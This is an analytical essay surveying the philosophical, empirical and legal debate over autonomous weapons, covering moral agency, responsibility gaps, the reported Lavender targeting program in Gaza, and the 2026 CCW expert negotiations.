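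Psychopaths can often tell what others feel but don't share the feeling, and many behave badly. This doesn't settle whether acting for moral reasons requires shared feeling. Semler points out that psychopaths have other problems, including poor self-control, and that they may simply be moral agents who act badly.

Véliz can reply that everyone in the refugee and octopus examples can feel something. A man who has never fled his home, for example, has still been afraid. Semler recognises this problem and admits that the argument is partly speculative, because no known being has moral understanding without consciousness. Semler concludes that defenders of the consciousness requirement now need to explain what a small amount of feeling adds that knowledge about feelings cannot.

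That seems a fair result, but it shows only that an unfeeling moral agent may be possible. Semler expects a "long road" to artificial moral agents. Even if moral agency doesn't require feeling, the weapon on the hill may lack several of the abilities on the list. It can detect a child and hold its fire, but nothing in the example suggests that it could explain why killing the child would be wrong or apply that explanation to a new situation. Engineers can test for those abilities, but there is no agreed test for consciousness.

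Semler also replies to Purves, Jenkins and Strawser that if the problem is that nobody can write morality down, it comes from how people program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness. Even if a machine passed every test, people might still have good grounds for reserving some decisions for moral agents who can suffer.

### What the mortar crew are owed

So far the argument has been about the shooter. The two men at the mortar die in both versions, and it isn't obvious why they should care what went on inside the weapon.

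Skerker and colleagues think the soldiers are wronged in only one of the two versions. Normally everyone has a right not to be attacked. To explain how soldiers can kill each other without violating it, they describe a "martial contract". People have a duty to support just institutions, including those of other countries, which is why a tourist has to obey the local police. For soldiers in wartime, that duty includes giving up the right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who keep the rules. In exchange, they may attack those enemies. The contract is a model of what someone takes on by becoming a soldier, not an agreement anyone signs. Both sides benefit because each can defend its people while the rules limit the suffering.

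A soldier can give up this right only to someone who is capable of having duties. Such a person must be able to recognise moral reasons, judge when to hold back and grasp the value of human life. Skerker and colleagues think people come to grasp that value by knowing they will die, having plans and attachments of their own, and then seeing that other people value their lives in the same way. They cannot conceive of a machine doing this. An officer also cannot pass on his own permission to kill, just as an accountant who may read a client's papers may not send them to another firm. So the officer who deploys the weapon wrongs the mortar crew, though the soldier with the missile would not have wronged them.

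One objection is that officers already kill with missiles, and nobody asks whether a missile grasps the value of life. Skerker and colleagues answer that a missile officer on a submarine chooses the target himself and, though far away, can still struggle with what he is doing. An autonomous weapon chooses the target, so it comes between the officer and the person killed. Skerker and colleagues accept that a crude weapon is only a tool, and they think a full moral agent could be a party to the contract. Their argument against autonomous weapons therefore applies to machines that can choose targets well but cannot understand what killing means. As with the clever landmine, making a crude weapon more discriminating could turn it from a permissible tool into a wrong done to enemy soldiers.

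The contract is supposed to reflect rules that soldiers on both sides could accept because they benefit from them, but such rules might permit machines. If machines were better than people at recognising surrender, a soldier choosing the rules before a war might well prefer to face them, since he would be less likely to be killed while surrendering. Skerker and colleagues would say that he can't give up a right to a machine, whatever he prefers. But he could perhaps give the enemy officer permission to use one, and their argument against this depends heavily on the comparison with the accountant.

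Skerker and two colleagues are fairly modest about their argument. Many philosophers reject the idea that soldiers on both sides have equal permission to kill, and the three mainly want to explain why so many people find death by robot horrifying. One of them finds it no worse than being killed by a terrorist.

Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, doubts that such reactions are a good guide and examines the claim that autonomous weapons violate human dignity. For civilians, he applies the Kantian rule that nobody may treat innocent people merely as a means. Someone who programs an autonomous weapon to kill civilians breaks this rule in the same way as someone who bombs civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender. The wrong therefore lies in how the weapon is used, not in the type of weapon.

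An argument from dignity is harder to apply to enemy soldiers, because in combat they have no claim against intentional attack. Leveringhaus contrasts two traditions. One judges a killing by the killer's intentions, and the other by whether the target has made himself liable to attack, for instance by posing an unjust threat. The mortar crew are shelling refugees, so on the second view it may be permissible to kill them whatever the shooter's reasons, or even if the shooter has none. The right-reasons argument needs something closer to the first view. Leveringhaus concludes that autonomous weapons are not morally repugnant as such, but that their unpredictability currently makes them a problem.

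### Soldiers who only obey

Real soldiers often act for poor reasons. The man with the missile might have waited because his sergeant told him to, or because he feared a court martial. He might have fired because he hated the enemy. If killing is acceptable only when the killer acts for moral reasons, many lawful killings in every war are unacceptable.

Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, replies to Purves, Jenkins and Strawser that a weapon that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. Young argues that such a weapon is morally preferable to regular troops, who will probably act for the right reasons but may not. Only ideal soldiers, who always act for the right reasons, would be better, and even then an army might choose the weapons to save lives.

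Skerker and colleagues, two of whom helped to write the original argument, concede that it "cuts both ways". If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines. They therefore require only the *capacity* to act for moral reasons, whether or not someone uses it on a given day. A soldier who fires only because of an order meets this requirement because he has that capacity, while a machine still does not. They would also rule out trained dogs, children and sociopaths who enjoy killing.

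This version is more plausible, but the capacity's main practical value is that the soldier might use it to spare the target. Leveringhaus has argued elsewhere from an example by the philosopher Michael Walzer, in which a soldier comes upon an enemy who is naked, perhaps bathing. The law lets the soldier shoot, but he may see a fellow human being and decide not to, whereas a machine would fire. On this view, the ability to do otherwise is valuable in itself when someone's life is at stake.

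Misselhorn replies that mercy isn't always admirable. It would be wrong, for example, to let a bank robber escape with a hostage out of compassion for the robber. If soldiers sometimes had a moral duty to kill, the ability to refrain would have no value in those cases. She then argues that soldiers have no such duty in war. Arkin's design derives a duty to kill from military necessity, but he grades necessity from 1 to 5, and she thinks a strict duty can't come in grades. If killing is at most permitted, someone must decide whether to kill when he could rightly refrain, and must answer for that decision.

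Her argument works well for the bathing soldier, who threatens nobody at that moment, but less well for the mortar crew. If the crew will go on killing refugees until someone stops them, and the missile is the only way to do it, holding fire looks much more like letting the robber leave with the hostage. Some duties can also be weaker than others and still be duties.

MacIntosh (2017) argues that deploying a robot is ethically not much different from sending a soldier who is more or less obedient or "morally discerning". In each case, a commander entrusts a task to an agent outside his direct control and has to take its limitations into account. A commander wouldn't send his least discerning soldier to guard a crowded market, and on MacIntosh's view he should think about the robot in the same way. But the comparison leaves out that an obedient soldier can refuse an order nobody expected him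 to question, whereas a weapon like Arkin's refuses only in the cases its designers foresaw.

### Fewer deaths against better motives

Even if the weapon's lack of reasons counts against it, the protection it gives soldiers may count for more. Riesen bases his case on the principle that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death. Strawser had used this principle to defend remotely piloted drones, but he thought the objections to autonomous weapons were strong enough to override it. Riesen extends it to psychological and moral risk, meaning the risk of trauma and of becoming guilty of a wrongful killing. He argues that if a weapon follows the laws of war as reliably as a drone with a human operator, it spares young soldiers all three risks.

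Riesen makes an unusual argument about guilt. He compares a commander who alone approves a strike that will kill three civilians with a panel of eleven people who vote on it. If the strike turns out to be wrong, he thinks it is better for eleven people to share the guilt, because doubling a person's guilt more than doubles how bad it is for them. As an invented example, suppose the badness is the square of the amount of guilt. One person with 11 units then has a burden of 121, while eleven people with 1 unit each have a combined burden of 11. An autonomous weapon would spread guilt in a similar way among designers, testers and officials.

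This treats guilt mainly as a harm to the guilty and doesn't count the three dead civilians. Guilt also makes people careful. Riesen replies that sharing out the guilt can't make a machine careless. That is true, but sharing it out could make the designers and testers careless.

His other argument does concern the people being attacked. Like Arkin, he points out that robots don't need to protect themselves and so can be cautious. He adds that they could use non-lethal force where soldiers would find it too dangerous. Riesen cites John Canning's idea of a machine that aims at weapons instead of people, so that a frightened civilian with a gun would be disarmed rather than killed. On the road outside the town, such a machine would try to destroy the mortar and leave the crew alive. As Riesen acknowledges, remotely piloted machines would have this advantage too, so it supports robots in general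 more than autonomous ones.

Riesen concludes that research should continue and that any case for a ban has to outweigh these benefits, which he considers strong but not decisive reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser allow that fewer mistakes could outweigh the lack of right reasons, so the two sides are closer than they look. They still disagree about how many lives a machine would have to save to make up for that lack, though neither side gives a number.

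Some philosophers would object to settling the question by counting lives. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) also defends the use of autonomous weapons, but on the basis of each person's rights rather than total benefits across people. This answers critics such as Skerker and colleagues more directly, because someone who thinks the weapon violates the mortar crew's rights will not be satisfied to hear that it saves lives elsewhere.

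For civilians, though, both the numbers and the rights seem to support using the machine. Each civilian has a right not to be a target, and in Danaher's example the soldier violates it four times as often as the machine. Anyone who prefers the soldier has to accept fifteen more bad targets in every hundred attacks for the sake of his moral judgement. That would be very hard to defend, but the figures are invented, and this argument needs real ones as much as Arkin's does.

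## Targets chosen by software in Gaza, and who answers for the deaths

Real error rates for choosing targets seldom become public. One of the few reported rates is for Lavender, a program the Israeli military used in Gaza. Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that it picked the wrong person about 10% of the time. The military denies most of what they said, so the figure remains an allegation.

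On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 240. Israel began bombing Gaza the same day. In April 2024, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) gave the first public account of the Lavender program. The magazine and its Israeli sister publication, Local Call, interviewed six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that generated targets. +972 also shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024).

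### What the six officers alleged

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and staff compiled the evidence against each one by hand. After 7 October it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever his rank. Israel hadn't routinely tracked the junior members, so the army used Lavender to find them. Four of the officers said Lavender marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants.

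About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% had a link to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the program's lists without looking at the raw intelligence or asking why it had picked someone. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, long enough to confirm that it was a man. (The army assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings.)

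Other programs, including one known as "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people on the list and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family's house. The army usually struck there, often at night, because the men were easier to find at home. It used unguided bombs against junior militants because they are cheaper, and these bombs can destroy a whole building. Two officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks. It allowed more than 100 for some senior commanders.

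The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. One, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Another, A., said the high civilian limits applied for most of his service, and the army supposedly approved the wholesale use of Lavender only about two weeks into the war. The officers may have worked in different units or remembered the dates differently. Even if every officer was honest, the discrepancy makes it hard to estimate how many people died because of Lavender.

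### The denial, and what outsiders could check

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told +972 that its analysts independently examine every target. In a longer reply, published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) called claims that software autonomously selects targets, and that strikes break international law, "completely false". It described Lavender as a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It said that being in the database is not enough to make someone a target. By its account, an analyst has to identify him, an authorised officer has to approve the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after assessing the expected civilian harm from that particular attack.

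Much of this reply describes the rules that officers have to follow. If the army followed those rules in the autumn of 2023, the six officers are wrong, but the reply includes no strike records or review times to show whether it did. The accounts of six anonymous people also can't prove what a whole army did.

Some parts of the story have better support. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes a presentation from February 2023, months before the war, by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which rated people on how likely they were to be associated with a militant group. The unit had first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. +972 Magazine obtained a recording in which the same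 officer said that his unit ranks the results and sets the threshold, and that people make the final decisions.

Human Rights Watch also confirmed that the military uses a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does. The organization could not confirm other technical details or document when and where the military used any of these tools.

There is good evidence that the Israeli military had software for scoring people and for tracking them to a location. Officers reported the 37,000 names, the 10% error rate, the 20-second checks and the limits of 15 or 20 civilians, but the military disputes their account.

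### How a likeness becomes a target

Human Rights Watch thinks the tool in the presentation uses *positive-unlabelled learning*. Analysts give the software a set of people they already believe are militants. Everyone else in the data is unlabelled and may or may not be a militant. The software looks for features that are common in the first group and rarer in the second, then scores the unlabelled people by how many of those features they share. According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100.

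A 2021 book by the then commander of Unit 8200 gives examples of features that could raise a person's score, such as being in a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses. Frequent phone changes might be a useful clue in peacetime, but in a war they flag many more civilians, because families flee, lose phones and lend them to each other.

The result also depends on who is in the first group. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't consider militants, and civil defence workers. If so, resembling a rescue worker could raise a man's score.

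Someone must decide how high a man's score has to be for him to become a target. Suppose a town has 100,000 men, of whom 2,000 are fighters. 900 fighters and 100 other men score 90 or more, 500 fighters and 500 others score in the 80s, and 300 fighters and 1,700 others score in the 70s. Each strike kills the targeted man and, on average, four bystanders.

| Cut-off score | Men marked | Fighters | Not fighters | Share wrong | Bystanders killed | Civilians killed per fighter |
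|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 10% | 4,000 | 4.6 |
| 80 | 2,000 | 1,400 | 600 | 30% | 8,000 | 6.1 |
| 70 | 4,000 | 1,700 | 2,300 | 57.5% | 16,000 | 10.8 |

The last column counts both bystanders and men wrongly marked as fighters. Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 80 doubles the list. Half of the added men aren't fighters, which raises the error rate for the whole list to 30%. The change kills 500 more fighters and 4,500 more civilians, or nine civilians for each fighter. Lowering the cut-off again, to 70, kills about 32 more civilians for each additional fighter. As with Patriot's false alarms, errors rise this quickly because real targets are rare, with 49 civilians for every fighter.

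B. said that on days when the army ran short of targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He also said that the 37,000 was a peak and that the number depended on the threshold. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those people had no link to Hamas. But a sample checked at one threshold is weak evidence of the error rate in a longer list produced at a lower one. If the staff drew their sample when the threshold was higher, the real number of errors was probably larger.

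Even the 90% figure is hard to interpret, because a person can be linked to Hamas without being a fighter. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, including its police, so a policeman who took no part in the fighting could count as a correct result in the sample and still be a civilian under the law of war.

### The number of bystanders

The other important setting is how many civilians may die with each target. In the officers' account, a man at home with ten relatives was a permitted target under a limit of 15 but not under a limit of five. Changing the limit could therefore expose or protect his family without any change to the software. B. said the limit fell from 15 to five after a week and then went up again. B. said the lower limit made it "really difficult" to attack because whole families were at home.

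The invented table in Arkin's ethical governor allowed no collateral damage for the least important targets. For a real-world comparison, +972 Magazine cites General Peter Gersten, an American deputy commander in the war against Islamic State. He said his forces would have accepted 30 civilian deaths to kill Osama bin Laden, but typically none to kill a low-level commander.

A fixed limit is hard to reconcile with the rule of proportionality, which applies to each attack separately. The same limit of 15 would apply to a man who makes rockets, a man who guards a warehouse, and a man whose score indicates an even chance that he is a fighter. In half of the cases like the last one, the strike would bring no military advantage, but the limit on bystander deaths would stay the same. A. told the magazine that "the principle of proportionality did not exist" in practice. The IDF denies this and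 says that its procedures do not permit strikes by category.

### Who made it cold

B., who had himself lost people on 7 October, defended the program in one respect. He said that "the machine did it coldly" and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

He has a point, because grief and anger do make soldiers dangerous, as Arkin argued. But if the officers are right, anger still influenced the people who set the policy the program applied. The officers described the mood after the attack as vengeful, and said it greatly influenced how many civilians they were allowed to kill.

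Even if the program had a lower error rate than human analysts, it could still mark more people by mistake, because it picks so many more targets. Suppose analysts pick 100 targets and get 20% of them wrong, so they mark 20 people in error. A program that picks 37,000 targets and gets 10% of them wrong marks 3,700 people in error. In earlier wars, analysts built each case by hand, which kept the list to a few dozen names and so protected people, whether or not anyone intended it to.

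The software's task was to find people who resembled known militants. That task did not involve considering the children in the next room, so it is fair to call the program amoral. But most of what shocks people about the reported campaign came from human decisions: to count junior militants as targets, to wait until they were home, to save the guided bombs for others, and to allow 15 deaths. One officer said he added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative when the pace of attacks dropped, and that "in retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made."

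### Twenty seconds

Lavender is formally a decision-support system, because a person approves each target. Whether that approval was more than nominal depends on what the person could find out about the target and what they had the power to do.

According to the officers, the check could only catch a mistake if the person targeted was a woman. B. said that the most common mistake happened when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. A male voice would pass the check, and the bomb would then hit the wrong man and his family. Listening for an hour would catch no more of these errors than listening for 20 seconds, because the reviewer needed other information, such as who was using the phone that day.

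At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, the same list would take 18,500 hours, or roughly a month's work for a hundred people. Trained analysts are scarce in a war, and one of the officers argued that there was no time to build a case against every junior militant. But time was short partly because of the number of targets the army wanted, and it could have attacked fewer people.

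Newer software could make human approval a formality even when the reviewer has plenty of time. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) examines agents built on language models. These agents plan their own steps and use other programs to carry them out. A commander might tell such an agent that one of several trucks holds a hostage and ask which one. The agent decides which cameras to consult, which reports to rely on and when it has enough evidence, then presents a conclusion with reasons.

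Davidovic argues that the features that make these agents attractive also make human judgement ineffectual, because the software now takes the initiative and does the interpreting. An officer can reject an agent's answer but can't easily see which questions it left out. (Over-reliance on automated advice, which contributed to the Patriot shootdowns, would make this worse.) Davidovic concludes that some of these agents, particularly those that combine battlefield data, can't justifiably be used in lethal operations for the foreseeable future.

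Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with this. But the US Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 publicly calls for agents to help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

Staff officers already filter what a general sees, and a defender of these systems could point out that nobody calls the general's approval nominal for that reason. The comparison is partly fair, but a general can ask a staff officer what he left out and hold him to account if he hid something. A software agent can also answer that question, but a commander would need some way to check that the answer matches what the software did.

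### Sparrow's argument that nobody is to blame

The philosopher Robert Sparrow's 2007 paper "Killer Robots" started much of the debate about responsibility. In *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, Sparrow (2010) recalled writing it partly because he saw a real danger that military robots would "blur the responsibility for killing" until nobody could answer for particular deaths.

He imagined an aircraft, flown by sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal. With no pilot, there are three candidates for the blame.

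The programmers might have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, they also couldn't have predicted what it would do, so blaming them would be a little like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander sent the aircraft but did not choose the target. Sparrow thought that the more the machine acts on its own reasons, the less fair it is to blame the person who gave the order. He also argued that punishing the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer.

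Just-war theory requires that somebody can justly answer for wrongful killing. Sparrow concluded that using autonomous weapons would be unethical because nobody could fairly answer for the wrongful deaths they caused. This problem, known as a responsibility gap, would remain even if a weapon broke the law only once in a million attacks.

### Commanders, shared blame and tools

Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* gives the most detailed reply. He first objects to Sparrow's claim that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. He says that by that standard no soldier has ever acted autonomously, because soldiers fight under someone's direction for the ends of a political community, and responsibility in war has always been shared.

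His main example is a crime committed by people. Four American soldiers deployed to Iraq took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl, Abeer Qassim Hamzah al-Janabi. One of them, Steven Green, also killed her parents and her six-year-old sister. The Army had needed a waiver to enlist Green, who had a criminal record. He had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. On a medical form, he listed his interests as "None other than killing Iraqis."

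Schieman argues that Green is fully to blame for what he did, and that his leaders are also to blame for leaving him armed and on duty. Their blame doesn't reduce his, because blame isn't a fixed quantity to be divided. The leaders didn't intend the murders or know that they would happen, but they had good reason to think that Green couldn't be trusted to kill only lawful targets, and ignoring it was a moral failure.

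This is the idea behind *command responsibility*, which extends to machines quite easily. A commander who uses a weapon that can't tell fighters from civilians, in a place full of civilians, is to blame for the result even if he didn't pick the victims. In Schieman's view, the machine is a sophisticated tool that deserves neither praise nor blame. The people who delegate a task to it have to ask whether it can do the task and whether they should let it.

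Sparrow could answer that Green's leaders had warnings, whereas a weapon trained by machine learning may behave well in every test and then bomb a surrendering column. But armies can foresee that a new weapon will behave in ways they didn't predict, and sending it out without enough testing is negligent. If the testing was thorough and the failure was a freak, perhaps nobody is to blame, and people would call the deaths an accident, as they would if a well-maintained gun burst. Sparrow's argument needs a machine independent enough to excuse the commander but not independent enough to bear the blame itself, and it isn't clear that any weapon has to be like that.

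Lavender, as the officers describe it, falls well short of that. They say the army measured the error rate before it approved the lists. Everyone involved could therefore predict that a list of tens of thousands would contain thousands of wrong names, and that is enough foresight for blame even though nobody could predict which names were wrong. The largest share would belong to whoever approved the lists on those terms and set the casualty limits, with smaller shares for officers like B., who knew how little they were checking.

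Schieman recognises that his answer has a worrying implication. New weapons require more foresight and competence from more people, so many of us could come to share the blame for wrongful killings by machines acting on our behalf.

Sharing blame can also mean that nobody feels it or faces consequences. Central Command, for example, disciplined nobody after the Patriot shootdowns. That gap in accountability was a practical problem, not a puzzle about machine agency, and better philosophy would not have closed it.

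*Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, an article about decisions to go to war, proposes to close the gap in responsibility in advance by creating oversight bodies and having one actor take responsibility for the decisions of another that can't bear it, such as a machine. This would at least give the bereaved someone to question. It could also produce an official whose job is to take the blame for systems he can't control, unless the role comes with the power to stop them.

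A more modest remedy is to keep better records of who lowered a cut-off, when they did it, and who approved each name. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) warns against treating such traceability as accountability. In Gaza, a complete log of 20-second approvals would help an investigator a great deal, but somebody would still have to start an investigation and be willing to act on the findings.

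### How people blame a machine

In *AI in the Sky* (2019), the psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz tested whom people blame in practice. In three survey studies, participants read about a military dilemma. The decision-maker could launch a missile at a terrorist compound and risk killing a child, or cancel the strike to protect the child and risk a terrorist attack. The researchers varied whether the decision-maker was a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI, and whether it launched or cancelled the strike.

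About 72% of participants were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, but only 51% about the drone. Those who did judge the machines held them to much the same standard as the pilot, with more than 80% saying that the decision-maker should launch.

The decision affected how people assigned blame afterwards, but differently for the human than for the machines. Malle and colleagues attribute this to the chain of command. People readily see a pilot as part of a military structure, which can justify his actions. They are less likely to see a machine that way, so they are less likely to accept the same justification for its actions.

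These results are useful evidence of how juries, voters and bereaved families might assign blame, but they can't show that a drone deserves it. They do suggest a risk to accountability, because a person who sees an AI as outside the chain of command may be less likely to ask who in that chain set its cut-off. The studies used a written dilemma with a single decision, so they don't show how people would judge thousands of approvals spread over many officers.

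### Sparrow and Schwarz in September 2026

Sparrow still supports a ban on autonomous weapons. In *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here*, an interview Jacobin published on 20 September 2026, he discussed a Russian drone that had reportedly killed three Ukrainian civilians that summer. The New York Times had described the drone as fully autonomous, but Sparrow wasn't sure that it was. It could recognise propane tanks and crash into them, but people had chosen gas tanks as its target and had fired it towards a particular gas station.

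He added that older weapons could do the same, such as the Israeli Harpy, which circles until an air-defence radar switches on and then dives into it. He finds it hard to worry much about an anti-tank mine that can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle, but sees more reason to worry about something like a language model choosing targets. He thinks people will hand over more and more targeting decisions to machines unless they act together to stop it.

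Sparrow's view of the Ukrainian case seems quite close to Schieman's. If people chose the kind of target and the place, they can answer for the deaths, and there is no responsibility gap. His 2007 argument was about more independent machines. Sparrow has since added an argument that doesn't depend on a gap: using autonomous weapons fails to show respect for enemy soldiers. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies that the same is true of weapons armies already accept. A crew firing long-range artillery shows no obvious respect for the people it kills either.

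Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thinks the debate has become too narrow. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published on 28 September 2026, she complains that years of work on the responsibility gap have mostly turned into work on compliance, meaning how to design a responsible system or make it meet the law's requirements. She points out that a lawful act isn't necessarily ethical.

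She traces "responsibility" to Latin roots meaning to pledge again, or in return. To be responsible is to answer to someone, so it is a relation between people, and people subjected to force have to count in it as humans, not as data points. Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, had already argued that ethics has "taken a leave of absence" from armed forces that can inflict violence at machine speed.

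A lawyer could fairly object that a relation between people doesn't tell a court whom to convict. Gunners and bomber crews have also killed people they never saw for more than a century, so the distance Schwarz describes didn't begin with AI. Still, her approach picks out a problem that the search for a culprit can miss. An army could log every approval, name a responsible officer for every strike and keep each strike within a lawyer's reading of proportionality, and still kill far more people than it would have without the software. Schwarz would have the army ask whether its current actions are likely to lead to a more violent future. Going by the officers' account of Gaza, the army would have had to ask this when it decided that it needed tens of thousands of targets, before anyone set a cut-off.

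## Governments' rules on machine decisions to kill

Governments can change the laws under which an army decides how many bystanders may die with each target. For more than ten years, diplomats in Geneva have discussed new rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty has separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a new protocol. In September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on what rules for autonomous weapons might contain, and in November the parties met to decide what to do with the experts' text.

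### Duties for people, none for the weapon

The expert group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, and adopted its report on 4 September. He summarised it at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report describes the weapons, sets out prohibitions and regulations under the law of war, requires control and human judgement, and lists measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. It is not binding, because the group's task was only to draft elements of a possible agreement.

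Whether a weapon fits the description depends on what it can do. According to the United Nations transcript of the group's last day, In den Bosch explained that a system's purpose or primary function makes no difference. Patriot therefore seems to fit even when its crew runs it in semi-automatic mode, because it can fire without them. In den Bosch also distinguished a class of targets from a specific group the attackers chose themselves. A weapon may fall outside the description if an officer sends it against one tank formation he has identified, but it falls inside if he sends it to look for tanks and the software decides which objects to attack.

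The duties in these rules all belong to states and people. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), an earlier draft from the GGE on LAWS expert group, prohibits attacks on civilians with autonomous weapons. It also requires states not to acquire or transfer systems that they cannot use lawfully, except for the few they need for training and countermeasures. In *Box V* (2026), a March statement, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed a sentence in the draft under which responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

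Governments agree with Schieman that the weapon is a sophisticated tool rather than a moral agent. A state that accepts this principle cannot blame the software for a massacre. Governments did not need to settle whether a machine could act for reasons, or whether a moral agent must have feelings, to adopt it.

The experts had more trouble agreeing on how the weapon must behave. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version omits ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The summary by In den Bosch still includes a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects.

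Losing the words "ethical considerations" may matter less than it appears to, because a bare reference to ethics gives an officer nothing specific to do. The technical terms could have given more guidance. In a United Nations transcript from 2 September, one delegation pointed out that these terms have separate meanings. A system can indeed be predictable without being explainable, or explainable without being predictable. A tank recogniser might make mistakes at the same rate in every test although nobody can explain why, while a program with readable rules might behave unexpectedly because its map is out of date. The delegation also argued that a system needs only enough predictability and explainability to inform human judgement, but "enough" leaves each armed force to decide how much it needs to know about a weapon before using it.

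### Control and human judgement, in that order

Earlier drafts required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that In den Bosch moved this phrase from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. In the last week of talks, he suggested reversing the order to "control and human judgment".

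The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that delegates discussed this change in wording for much of an afternoon. Israel supported it because the old phrase might suggest that a person must control the system continuously while it operates. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgement when they design a weapon, set its limits, plan the mission and switch it on. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only part of the controls a weapon may need. Portugal had insisted that control must be inherently human, and Greece accepted the new word order only because the text explained that humans exercise the control.

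The dispute over word order was partly about timing. One proposal would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this contradicted the idea of autonomy and was impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. That is a fair objection to requiring a person to approve every shot. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide, which was too little time.

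The Red Cross (ICRC) took a middle position in the same debate. It said the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. They must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. The draft's measures for doing so included limits on the kind of target, the area and the duration, and the Red Cross also wanted to limit the number of attacks.

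A hypothetical case shows how limits on a mission's length and number of attacks work. An officer checks that an area is free of civilians and sends in a weapon that hunts tanks. Ten civilian vehicles an hour then drive into the area, and the software mistakes one in 50 for a tank and attacks it. That gives an average of 0.2 wrongful attacks in a one-hour mission and 4.8 in a 24-hour mission. If the officer also limits the weapon to two attacks, it can hit at most two civilian vehicles, however long it flies. Both limits work by keeping the mission close to the situation the officer judged, without making the software better at recognising tanks.

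States disagreed about whether they would have to use such limits. Canada did not think states were obliged to take all the measures together. The Red Cross said the measures were already a minimum and that treating them as optional would make them meaningless. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" would turn safeguards into options and that human involvement might become merely "remote or procedural". On the last day, Turkey said for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond the existing law of war.

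### What the Red Cross wants to ban

In *Autonomous weapon systems raise ethical concerns for society* (Maurer, 2021), the then president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a ban on two kinds of autonomous weapons, those that are unpredictable and those designed to target humans, and for strict regulation of the rest. In an advocacy paper for the 2026 talks, the ICRC adds that the law of war already restricts autonomous weapons but "does not provide all the answers".

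The case against unpredictable weapons is that a commander who cannot foresee roughly whom a weapon will hit cannot judge whether the harm is proportionate. Using the weapon anyway risks the lives of people who had no say in the decision. The Red Cross contrasts such weapons with a bullet, which has a distinct and predictable path (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The argument doesn't depend on any theory about the machine's mind and would apply equally to an unpredictable poison gas.

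The case against weapons that target people is more openly moral. The Red Cross says that life-and-death decisions must never be handed to machines, a view close to the arguments from dignity and right reasons. One difficulty is that a weapon that attacks tanks also kills their crews, without a person choosing those particular men. The ban would allow this, yet forbid a weapon that targets the same men once they have climbed out. If the wrong lies in a machine deciding who dies, it is hard to see why being inside a tank should matter.

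The distinction makes better sense as a rule about recognition. A tank remains a military object whoever is driving it, but a man on foot may be a soldier, a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender. The Red Cross applied similar reasoning to objects. It told the experts that autonomous weapons should attack only things that are military by nature, because something that is military only through its use or location may have become civilian again by the time the weapon strikes. For example, officers using a house as a command post may leave, and the family may return.

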